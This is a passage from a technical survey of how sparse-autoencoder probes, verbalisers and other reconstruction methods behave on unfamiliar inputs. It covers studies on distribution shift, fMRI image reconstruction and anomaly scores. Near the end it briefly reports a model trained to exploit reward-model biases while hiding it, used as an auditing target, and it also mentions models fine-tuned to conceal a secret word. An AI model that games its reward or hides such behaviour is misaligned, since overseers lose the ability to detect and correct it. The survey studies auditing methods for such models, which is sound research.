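Because the choice of task can strongly affect such comparisons, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with tasks such as recognising basketball players and front-page headlines. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B. They compared probes trained on 16 or 128 features with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

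Because one of many methods may do best on a test set by luck, the team chose the method with the highest validation score for each dataset, then tested whether adding feature probes to the options improved the average test AUROC. With plentiful, balanced data, a feature probe had the highest validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding feature probes slightly lowered the average. Adding them also did not improve the average when there were few examples, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some training labels were wrong.

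To test distribution shift, the team used eight of the tasks, with 300 shifted examples each. Some shifts changed the language, others altered the form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tests. Because the validation data were not shifted, the team compared just one feature probe with logistic regression on the activations. Logistic regression generally transferred better.

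Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether spurious features explained the poor transfer of feature probes on three tasks. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features per task by how relevant their labels were, and removed the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another, while the third seemed to require all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses under shift, so spurious features were probably not the main cause.

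Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better in probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Other languages

A feature itself can fail on shifted inputs. One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", with the shifted examples in French. One feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. It was more active on the English phrase than on any of the 15 translations that Kantamneni and colleagues tried, and it wasn't active on the French one at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate this limit. A likely reason for the limit is that the dictionary's training text was mostly English.

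Features transferred better than raw activations in an earlier experiment at Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on each to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They tested the classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or written in base64, an encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. The feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier trained on raw activations.

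The team stresses that these results are preliminary, and they cover only one subject. The dictionary's training text included an unusually large share of biology, which may have made its features better suited to this task than those of a general dictionary. On human-written prompts, as opposed to synthetic ones, raw activations did slightly better than dictionary features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The feature classifier also relied on a spurious correlation. In the synthetic training data, requests for academic formatting tended to accompany harmless prompts, and the classifier gave a large weight to a feature for this formatting. When the team added formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers scored almost all of them as harmless.

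Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the SAE's error, x − x̂, and found that it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activation. The part of the activation that the SAE discards can therefore contain much of the relevant information. Where features alone did worse than raw activations, adding the error classifier's prediction closed the gap.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report that a classifier built on features detected toxic text in five languages better than a probe on the last token's activation. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on the results. With Gemma 2 9B, this gave F1 scores of 0.85–0.90, against 0.80–0.85 for the probe.

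When tested on other languages, classifiers trained on English features had F1 scores 15–20% lower than classifiers trained in those languages. Scores also varied more when classifiers used features instead of raw activations. The method uses every feature in the dictionary, so its success doesn't support the idea that a small number of meaningful features transfers better.

### Shifted images

Results on images are similarly mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on three vision networks' outputs for ImageNet photographs. They trained linear classifiers on either the dictionary features or the original outputs, and tested them on four datasets with ImageNet's classes but different kinds of image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

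| Network and input | ImageNet | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Artistic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original output | 83.23 | 75.00 | 62.18 | 58.19 | 75.15 |
| DINOv2, features | 83.84 | 75.46 | 63.38 | 61.83 | 66.31 |
| CLIP, original output | 79.67 | 70.16 | 53.50 | 42.07 | 57.54 |
| CLIP, features | 81.85 | 72.54 | 53.83 | 39.56 | 55.77 |
| ResNet, original output | 80.14 | 68.61 | 28.75 | 5.00 | 27.34 |
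| ResNet, features | 78.28 | 66.38 | 25.37 | 2.61 | 23.21 |

Averaged over the four shifted datasets, features reduce accuracy for every network, by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for ResNet, although Olson and colleagues present their results as evidence that features improve generalisation. With DINOv2, features raise accuracy on three of the four datasets, including by 3.6 points on the difficult photos, but lower it by 8.8 points on artistic images, such as paintings and cartoons. Olson and colleagues attribute ResNet's losses to its training on ImageNet alone, which may have made its representations less general.

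The team separately measured how well the dictionaries reconstruct the networks' outputs for images from outside ImageNet. TopK dictionaries did well on this test, but the type of dictionary made little difference to classification. A dictionary that reconstructs these outputs more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily have better features for classifying the images.

### From synthetic to real customer data

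The most practical result in favour of features comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. The team trained the probes on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy. The real messages varied more in format and length, and contained a different mix of personal information.

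Probes on SAE features found more of the personal information in real messages than any probe on raw activations did, and they lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic data to real messages. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the feature probes at finding exactly where each item started and ended, and beat them when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the feature probes. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this outcome, and outsiders can't rerun the test because Rakuten's data is private.

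The type of classifier may have favoured the features. Goodfire's best feature probe was a random forest, and its main probe on raw activations used XGBoost. Both combine many decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time. Such splits suit features better than coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning individually. Bricken and colleagues found that decision trees worked better on features than on raw activations, although logistic regression beat them both. The type of classifier can't explain Goodfire's whole result, because its attention probes, which don't split on single coordinates, transferred better than the XGBoost probe but still worse than the feature probes.

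Goodfire suggests other reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The distribution shift may have been larger, and the task was to classify each token instead of the whole prompt. Its dictionary had 8 times as many features as activation coordinates, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, so it may have split concepts into fewer narrow features. The activations came from Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't officially support Japanese, and much of the data was in Japanese. On synthetic English messages, probes on raw activations did better than feature probes.

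### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from how they combine tokens. Bricken and colleagues took the maximum over the prompt for each feature and for each coordinate of the raw activation. This is reasonable for features, because the maximum shows whether a feature was strongly active anywhere in the prompt, but it is less suitable for coordinates.

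Suppose a concept lies along (0.6, 0.8), and a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their scores along the concept direction are 1.8 and 3.2, so a feature for the concept has a maximum strength of 3.2 across the prompt. Taking the maximum of each coordinate instead gives (3, 4), which scores 5. A prompt with a single token at (3, 4) would give the same pooled result, so a classifier on the pooled coordinates can't distinguish the two prompts.

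Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on 60 of their datasets. The table's last column shows how often the feature probe beat the baseline on ordinary test data.

| Feature probe | Baseline on raw activations | Feature probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention | 8.7% |

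Pooling only the features raised their success rate about ninefold, but letting the baseline use attention pooling then cut that rate by more than half. Gallifant and colleagues compared features pooled over the whole text with the activation of the last token alone, so pooling could explain at least part of the features' advantage. The two SAE studies with the clearest negative results on shifted text, one by Kantamneni and colleagues and the other by Smith and colleagues, gave both kinds of probe similar access to the prompt. Goodfire's result is harder to dismiss because its attention probes were a stronger baseline than most.

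The outcome also depends on how well a single feature matches the concept. According to Smith and colleagues, feature probes tend to do better on simple tasks for which the dictionary has one highly relevant feature. The match has to hold on the unusual inputs too, as the "living room" feature shows. For a broad concept such as answerability, the dictionary may have different features for passages, equations and people. A feature chosen using labelled examples from one of these contexts would then not work in the others. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that such splitting contributed to their results.

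### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from using SAEs for detection, when they are better suited to discovery. In detection, someone names a concept in advance and wants to know which inputs contain it. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept itself, for example by asking which properties of a headline predict how many readers will click on it. Even a concept as familiar as surprise counts as "unknown" if the researcher didn't know beforehand that it was relevant. A dictionary with labelled features can supply a list of candidate concepts, which logistic regression can't do.

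The argument fits the results for harmful intent and most of the 113 datasets, where labelled examples already defined the concept. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also become competitive at detection, and cite some favourable results. Goodfire's customer-data test is one such case, since the company already knew what it wanted to detect.

A dictionary that helps researchers discover concepts in ordinary data may not do so on unusual inputs. In the headline example, the researchers trained the dictionary on headlines, so the text they studied was in distribution. To reveal an unfamiliar concept in another kind of text, the dictionary would need a feature that is active on the concept there and whose label is still accurate. A dense probe doesn't need such a feature, but it does need labelled examples, which nobody can collect for a concept they haven't thought of. Smith and colleagues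 noticed the question-mark cue through their features, before they had any reason to label it. Once researchers have found a concept this way, they can collect examples from several sources and train a dense probe to detect it.

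## Comparison with other reconstruction methods

SAEs are trained to reconstruct their inputs, and many other methods also reconstruct a signal from a compressed or indirect record of it. On unfamiliar inputs, these methods tend to fail in one of two ways. Some reproduce an anomaly so accurately that the reconstruction error does not reveal it, while others produce a convincing output that has little to do with the input.

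### Anomalies with no reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses each input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Engineers often detect anomalies, such as industrial faults or network intrusions, by training an autoencoder on normal data and treating a high reconstruction error as a warning. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an input can be arbitrarily far from the training data and still have zero reconstruction error.

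The proof is shortest for PCA. Centre the training data on zero, and let V be the matrix whose columns are the d principal directions that PCA keeps. These are perpendicular unit vectors, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. PCA rebuilds an input x as VVᵀx. Now choose any vector c of d numbers and construct the input a = Vc. Its reconstruction is

VVᵀa = V(VᵀV)c = Vc = a,

so the error is zero. The distance from a to a training point xᵢ is at least ‖c − Vᵀxᵢ‖, because projecting onto perpendicular directions never lengthens a vector. The training set is finite, so a long enough c puts a as far as one likes from every point in it.

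A linear autoencoder encodes with one matrix and decodes with another. At the optimum, the encoder computes MVᵀx for some invertible matrix M, and the decoder multiplies the result by VM⁻¹. M and M⁻¹ cancel, which leaves VVᵀx again, so the same distant inputs have zero error.

ReLU units prevent an autoencoder from reconstructing some inputs far from its training data, but not others. Bouman and Heskes consider training data on the diagonal of a plane. Suppose the data run from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and an autoencoder with one hidden unit, h = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2), outputs (h, h). It reconstructs (−1, −1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2, because the unit is inactive. It reconstructs (0.4, 0.6), which is close to the data, as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.02. But it reconstructs (1000, 1000) exactly, so the input farthest from the data has the lowest error of the three.

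Larger ReLU networks can behave in the same way, because they are also linear far from the data, apart from an offset. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on artificial two-dimensional data, using a bottleneck (the narrowest layer) that held a single number. With one cluster of data, an area well outside the cluster had a lower reconstruction error than much of the area inside it. With two clusters, the autoencoder also accurately reconstructed points in the empty space between them. Autoencoders with sigmoid units, which level off for extreme inputs, had no such low-error area far from the data, but a band between two clusters still had a lower error than many of the training points.

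The team found similar failures with images. They trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, again with a very small bottleneck, and searched the bottleneck for points that decode to an image the autoencoder can rebuild almost perfectly. One of these images shared some features with the digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s rebuilt a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

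The team generated these images with the decoder and selected them for their low error, so the images show that such inputs exist but not that a detector will often encounter them. The problem also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and sometimes disappeared from one pass through the training data to the next. One low-error area at the edge of the data contained slanted 1s, which is a reasonable generalisation. Users can't tell these cases apart by looking at a detector's error on normal data.

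### Convincing pictures from brain activity

The opposite failure is common in attempts to reconstruct what a person is seeing from functional MRI (fMRI), which records brain activity in small volumes called voxels. A "translator", often a linear regression, predicts image features from the voxel activity, and a generator turns these features into a picture. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues retested two methods that use text-to-image diffusion models as generators in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024). The features in these methods come partly from CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in a common space.

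Both methods gave good results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, on which their developers had tested them. The captions in that dataset form only about 40 clusters, such as aeroplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the training and test pictures fall into the same clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues then tested the methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures come from categories absent from its training set. The reconstructions were much worse but still looked realistic, even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape. An older method without text features gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets, so a lack of information in the Deeprecon recordings can't explain the failure.

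For one of the diffusion methods, the developers had generated five pictures from each recording and presented the one most similar to the picture the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test recordings. The selected pictures were still convincing, even though the shuffling had destroyed any connection between the recordings and the pictures people saw.

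Choosing the best of five attempts requires knowing the correct answer, but it works so well only because the pipeline produces a limited range of outputs that overlaps with the test set. If its outputs fell at random among 40 equally common clusters, five attempts would include the right cluster about 12% of the time, which would be enough to yield some striking examples.

The generator causes part of the problem. The diffusion methods produced the right kind of subject but not the same picture, even when the team gave the generator the picture's true features instead of features predicted from the brain. Even with a perfect translator, much of the image would still have come from the generator.

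A common measure of success can hide these errors. It asks whether the predicted features are closer to those of the true picture than to those of another test picture. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and a method can't distinguish pictures within a category but chooses correctly between categories with probability q. Its expected accuracy is

0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

For q = 1, this is 75% with two categories and almost 99% with 40, even though the method only classifies. When Shirakawa and colleagues left a whole cluster out of training, the translator often assigned every test picture from that cluster to a different cluster, but it still often scored above chance on the pairwise measure.

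### Why a translator repeats its training targets

Shirakawa and colleagues trace the translator's failure to what they call output dimension collapse. Let each row of a matrix X be a training recording, and each row of Y the features of the corresponding picture. Ridge regression gives the weights

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. For a new recording x, the prediction is

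ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀm = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ, with m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x.

The new recording determines only the weights mᵢ. Whatever the person sees, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets yᵢ and can't leave their span. (For probes, the earlier span argument confined the learned weights to the span of the training inputs; here the limit is on the outputs.)

For example, suppose the training pictures are aeroplanes with features (1, 0, 0) and giraffes with features (0, 1, 0). A new kind of picture has features (0.6, 0, 0.8). The best prediction in the span of the training features is (0.6, 0, 0), which omits the third feature and leaves a squared error of 0.64. A generator that receives (0.6, 0, 0) would probably draw an aeroplane, and nothing in the drawing would show that the third feature was missing.

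More varied training data can solve this problem. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and changed the number of clusters they came from. The translator never identified clusters missing from the training data when it was trained on only a few, but with enough training clusters it identified new ones as reliably as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, much more slowly than the exponential growth expected if the examples had to fill the space.

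*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) shows that a small training set causes collapse even if its pictures are varied. Deeprecon has 1,200 training pictures, whereas the image features have about a million coordinates, so the predictions span at most 1,200 dimensions. The lowest error any such regression could achieve comes from predicting the point in the training span closest to the true features, and this error can be computed without brain data. This minimum made up 70% of the translator's error on natural pictures from new categories and 40% of its error on artificial shapes.

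Sparse regression can make predictions outside the span of the training targets by choosing different voxels for each feature. The weights mᵢ then vary from feature to feature, so the prediction is no longer a single weighted sum of whole training targets. Suppose every training target is a multiple of (1, 1). With shared voxels, every prediction is also a multiple of (1, 1). If the first feature uses only the first voxel and the second feature uses only the second, a recording in which only the first voxel is active can produce the prediction (1, 0).

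However, the training data in this example can't show which voxel belongs to which feature, because the two features always have the same value. So sparse regression still needs training data that vary enough to reveal the right voxels. In Otsuka and colleagues' mathematical model, selecting a small set of voxels reduced the error when the set contained most of the relevant ones, but selecting voxels at random did not. The benefit was greatest when each feature depended on few voxels.

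On the real Deeprecon recordings, sparse regression did modestly better with features from an image classifier and no better with CLIP features. Noise can account for the small gain. In the model, each feature's signal has a variance of 1, and the team's reference noise level for these recordings has a variance of 25. Always predicting zero would give an error of 26 and predicting the signal perfectly would give 25, so no choice of voxels could reduce the error by more than about 4%.

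### Inverting image features and recovering text

A generator can also serve to recover a picture from a network's features. The method searches for a generator input z that minimises

‖φ(G(z)) − φ(x)‖²,

where G is the generator, x is the original picture and φ gives the network's features. The result is always G(z), so it can only be a picture that the generator is able to produce.

Shirakawa and colleagues tried such searches on VGG19, an image classifier with 19 layers. Searching over individual pixels without a generator produced reasonable pictures from features up to about the 11th layer. Adding a weak preference for image-like structure extended this to the 13th layer, and using a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. Later layers leave more of the picture undetermined, and the generator fills in the missing parts based on the images it was trained on. Those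 additions could easily be wrong for an unfamiliar picture, although this is an inference from how the method works, since the demonstration covers only three pictures.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues took a similar approach to text in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They trained a language model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a prompt from another model's activations. It reconstructed prompts accurately when given every token's activations, but less accurately when given only one token's. They also cite earlier work in which reconstruction was less accurate on text unlike the training passages. Because a language model writes the reconstructed text, a wrong word can fit its sentence as well as the right one.

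### Activations described in words

Li and colleagues recovered prompts to test verbalisers, which are language models that take the activations of another model (the target model) as input and describe them or answer questions about them. A correct answer may come from the target model's knowledge, the text of its prompt, or the verbaliser's own knowledge. Only the first reveals anything about the target model beyond its input.

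On standard questions, such as which currency a country uses, a trained verbaliser for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 accuracy. The same language model also scored 0.64 when it read the prompt without access to activations, and answering from the recovered prompts gave about 0.64. These questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser reads anything from the activations beyond the prompt.

To separate the sources, the team taught the target model facts about fictional people, such as their country and favourite food, and asked verbalisers about them. In the first version, the facts were typical of people with such names. In the second, the team shuffled the same facts among the people. In the third, it made up the names and facts entirely. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact. Patchscopes inserts the activation into a language model without further training.

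| Facts taught to the target model | Prompt only | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbaliser lost nearly all its accuracy once the name no longer hinted at the answer, although the target model had learned the facts. Patchscopes kept more of its accuracy, but its scoring is lenient because it produces one output per layer and counts as correct if any of them contains the answer. In a further test, the trained verbaliser knew the made-up facts but the target model didn't, and the verbaliser still gave the answer matching those facts in 12–45% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. Guessing would explain some of these matches, since each kind had at most ten possible answers, but probably not the highest rates.

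More varied training may help. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on about a million examples, which covered questions about system prompts, classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after an activation. They then tested the verbalisers on fine-tuned models whose activations were not in the training data. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The verbaliser named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The verbalisers matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks, and adding more kinds of training data usually improved their results.

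Recovering the prompt can't explain the secret-word result, because the prompt never contains the word. But the secrets were ordinary words such as "gold" and "moon", which the verbaliser had already learned, whereas the made-up facts in Li and colleagues' test were new to it. The two results are compatible if a verbaliser can describe a concept in an unfamiliar model's activations only when it has already learned that concept. The tests also differ in training data and in the models used, so this explanation is only a possibility. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that verbalisers remain hard to evaluate because one that only reconstructs the surrounding text can match the results of one that actually reads the activation.

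In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one language model describes an activation and a second checks the description by rebuilding the activation from that text alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the trained systems explained 60–80% of the variance. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstruction seems to depend on the descriptions' meaning and not on a hidden code.

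Even so, many of the descriptions made false claims about the prompt, and their rate stayed roughly the same as reconstruction improved. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about specific details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to be used to identify individual errors. The team measured false claims on text like the training data, so the rate could differ on unusual inputs.

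### Simplified networks

Interpretability researchers also replace parts of a network with simpler versions that they can understand. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network simplified in this way still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network must attend to the most recent one that is still open. They simplified the vectors that control this attention by keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most on training sequences.

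With four directions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original for familiar bracket structures. For unfamiliar structures, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the original's ability to generalise. Another simplification allowed attention to only one position at a time. It would have led them to overestimate that ability, because it did slightly better than the original, whose accuracy was about 75%, on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

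The team found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java functions. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages than on Java.

One reason is that a direction can matter to the network even if the activations vary little along it. The 2024 paper *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* illustrates this with a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. It reports that keeping two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

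Replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction simplifies a network in a similar way, and two experiments described earlier support this parallel. Reconstructions from Kissane and colleagues' web-trained SAE damaged next-token prediction more on chat than on web text, and Smith and colleagues' reconstructions lowered a probe's AUROC more on shifted prompts than on ordinary ones. Neither experiment shows whether an SAE can also make a network appear to generalise better than it does, as the single-position attention did.

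### Which failures apply to sparse autoencoders

The zero-error proof applies to SAEs only in a modified form, because an SAE's map changes with the set of active features. The earlier two-atom dictionary reconstructed a very large activation exactly, but its directions were perpendicular and it had no offsets. Real features overlap, and the L1 penalty makes their strengths too small, so a very low error is more plausible than zero error.

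This parallel is an inference, because Bouman and Heskes did not test SAEs. In the experiments with unfamiliar text, error rose moderately on average, so there may still be individual unusual inputs that an SAE reconstructs too well. One could search for them by decoding chosen feature strengths, much as Bouman and Heskes searched the bottleneck. One would also have to check that the network can produce the activations found this way.

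Output dimension collapse is less of a danger for an SAE's numerical output because an SAE receives the activation it has to rebuild, while a brain-to-image translator has to predict features it never receives. Deeprecon also has only about one training picture for every thousand feature coordinates, whereas Kissane and colleagues trained each dictionary on 400 million activations, far more than the number of coordinates in each activation. With that much data and more directions than coordinates, a dictionary's directions can span the whole activation space. But the reconstruction can use only the features active on a given input, and the dictionary may represent rare directions badly even if they are within its span.

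The decoder also has no learned model of images or language. It adds up vectors, so it has no tendency to make a wrong reconstruction look realistic. Researchers can measure the error on every new input because they have the original activation. For a picture reconstructed from brain activity, they can do this only if they already know what the person was seeing.

The words in an SAE's explanation come from its feature labels, which a language model usually writes before the new input arrives. Unlike a verbaliser, the labels therefore can't invent details about that input, but they also can't describe anything new in it. Every explanation is a list of existing labels, much as every prediction of a collapsed translator is a sum of old targets. The SAE's limit comes from its vocabulary rather than from a regression, but the result can be just as misleading. In the earlier three-atom example,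 the SAE labelled medical notation "legal text" because that was the closest direction in its dictionary.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this limit directly, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained on documents about a fictitious study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of them while hiding that it did so. An automated auditor then had to discover the cause of the model's odd behaviour.

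The team trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on general text that didn't mention the fictitious study. The SAE helped the auditor find features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions sometimes mentioned reward-model bias or even the study itself, and auditors that used them identified the cause more often.

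The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team built the natural language autoencoder from a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the study. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of the same model in which an SAE did help when its training data included the fictitious documents. An SAE could therefore represent the missing idea, but only after training on text that contained it.

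## Scores that flag unusual inputs

Probes and SAEs produce an output for every activation, even unfamiliar ones, so flagging unusual inputs requires a separate score. A user chooses a threshold based on scores for ordinary data and treats any input that scores above it as suspect. Some scores measure how far an activation lies from the training data. Others are based on how much several probes disagree about the activation or how an SAE reconstructs it.

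### Distance from the training data

Plain distance from the mean activation treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose the training data have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in a perpendicular direction. A displacement of 10 in the high-variance direction adds 1 to D², while a displacement of 5 in the low-variance direction adds 25.

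If there are fewer training examples than coordinates, the training activations don't vary at all in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small number ε to the variance in every direction. A displacement v in a direction without training variance then adds ‖v‖²/ε to D². The Mahalanobis distance is therefore most sensitive to these displacements, which typically don't change a linear probe's output, as explained earlier.

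In the earlier formatting example, the training activations were (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Their variance is 10 along the line through them and 0 perpendicular to it. With ε = 0.1, the distances are as follows.

| Input | Activation | Probe's classification | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, as in training | (1, 3) | Correct | 1.0 |
| Positive, formatting absent | (1, 0) | Correct | 9.0 |
| Positive, formatting reversed | (1, −3) | Wrong | 36.6 |
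| Positive, plus (0, 5) | (1, 8) | Correct | 31.2 |
| Negative, plus (0, 5) | (−1, 2) | Wrong | 25.2 |

The distance is high for all four unusual inputs, but the probe classifies two of them correctly, and one of those two has a higher distance than an input it misclassifies. The distance measures how unfamiliar an activation is, not how likely the probe is to be wrong.

The threshold should come from held-out data, because one based on the training examples would cause too many false alarms. New ordinary inputs vary slightly in directions that a small training set missed, and dividing by ε magnifies this variation.

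### Disagreement among probes

Several probes can fit the training data about equally well and disagree on other inputs. When one training example in ten had reversed formatting, the difference of means gave the direction (2, 4.8), while the maximum-margin direction was (1, 0). Both classify (1, 3) as positive, but (1, −3) scores −12.4 on the first and 1 on the second. This disagreement is a sign that the training data don't determine how to classify that input.

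Whether probes disagree also depends on how they were trained. If an input is unusual in a direction along which the training examples never differed, probes trained with a ridge penalty still agree, because they all ignore that direction. Unpenalised probes with different random starting weights give scores that spread out. Their disagreement helps detect such inputs, though any single unpenalised probe is unreliable on them.

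A Bayesian probe calculates how much plausible classifiers disagree about an input, without training many probes. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) extends linear probing to a distribution over classifiers. It separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little evidence, from aleatory uncertainty, which reflects how fuzzy the concept is to the network. An ordinary probe may output 0.5 because similar training examples had mixed labels, or because no training example was similar. Only the second case suggests that the input is outside the probe's range.

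"Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing" reports that these probes work with very few examples and that their uncertainty detects out-of-distribution data as well as classic methods do. Their advantage therefore lies more in separating epistemic uncertainty (how unsure the probe is) from aleatoric uncertainty (how fuzzy the concept is in the model) than in better detection.

In the simplest Bayesian probe, a linear regression, the epistemic uncertainty is a Mahalanobis distance in another form. Let the rows of X be n centred training activations, let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, and let τ² be the variance of each weight before training. The variance of the predicted score at a centred activation x is

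xᵀ(XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹x = (σ²/n) · xᵀ(XᵀX/n + εI)⁻¹x, where ε = σ²/(nτ²).

XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix, so the variance is a constant times D², and the two scores rank all inputs in the same order. Gaussian processes can also model curved boundaries, in which case the two rankings may differ.

Averaging over many possible probes reduces overconfidence far from the training data but doesn't eliminate it. As an activation moves away in a fixed direction, the mean and standard deviation of the probes' scores both grow in proportion to the distance. If the mean stays at twice the standard deviation, the average probability approaches 0.977 instead of 1. That is still high for an input unlike any training example, so it helps to check the standard deviation of the scores as well as the probability.

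*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) estimates a classifier's confidence from the input's distance to the decision boundary, its distance to the training set, and its similarity to training examples that the classifier predicted correctly. The paper applies the method to language models and reports that its estimates are more robust to distribution shift than those from methods that recalibrate a classifier's confidence after training.

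### The energy score

An SAE provides two further signs that an input is unusual: a high reconstruction error and the activity of rare features. Suresh and colleagues combine them in an energy score,

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which that feature is active.

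Suppose the squared error is 1.0 and s is 0.5, so the error term is 2. If the only active feature has a strength of 2 and was active on 10% of training examples, it adds 2 × log 9 = 4.4, for a total of 6.4. A second feature with a strength of only 1 adds more than the first if it was active on just 0.1% of training examples, because 1 × log 999 = 6.9, which raises the total to 13.3.

The logarithms have a basis in probability. If features were active independently, and each zᵢ were 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, the sum would equal the negative log probability of the active set, apart from a constant. The energy score uses strengths instead, so one feature with a strength of 10 adds as much as ten equally rare features with a strength of 1.

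Including activation strengths in the score helps detect extreme inputs. The earlier two-atom dictionary reconstructed (50, 0, 0) with no error. If its active feature had fired on a fraction p = 0.1 of the training examples, the energy score would be 50 × 2.2 = 110, compared with at most 4.4 for that feature in the training data. But features active on more than half of the training examples have negative weights, so with p = 0.9 the score would be −110 and the extreme input would appear very typical.

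Suresh and colleagues use only L1-trained dictionaries, but the energy score could also rise in a TopK dictionary, because replacing a common feature with a rare one of the same strength increases it.

### Typos and writing styles

The team tested the score on the small GPT-2 model trained on typo-free stories, in which typos also made more features active. The mean energy at layer 6 was 527.9 on clean text, 568.7 on the same text with typos in half of the words, 600.4 on Shakespeare, and 558.0 on more modern poetry. As the formula is written, the error term is about 1 for a typical training activation, so nearly all of these totals must come from the features. The team doesn't report how well each term works alone.

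An 8% rise in the mean is harder to detect the more the score varies between ordinary texts. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean texts from misspelled ones. Its comparisons include entropy, which measures how uncertain the network is.

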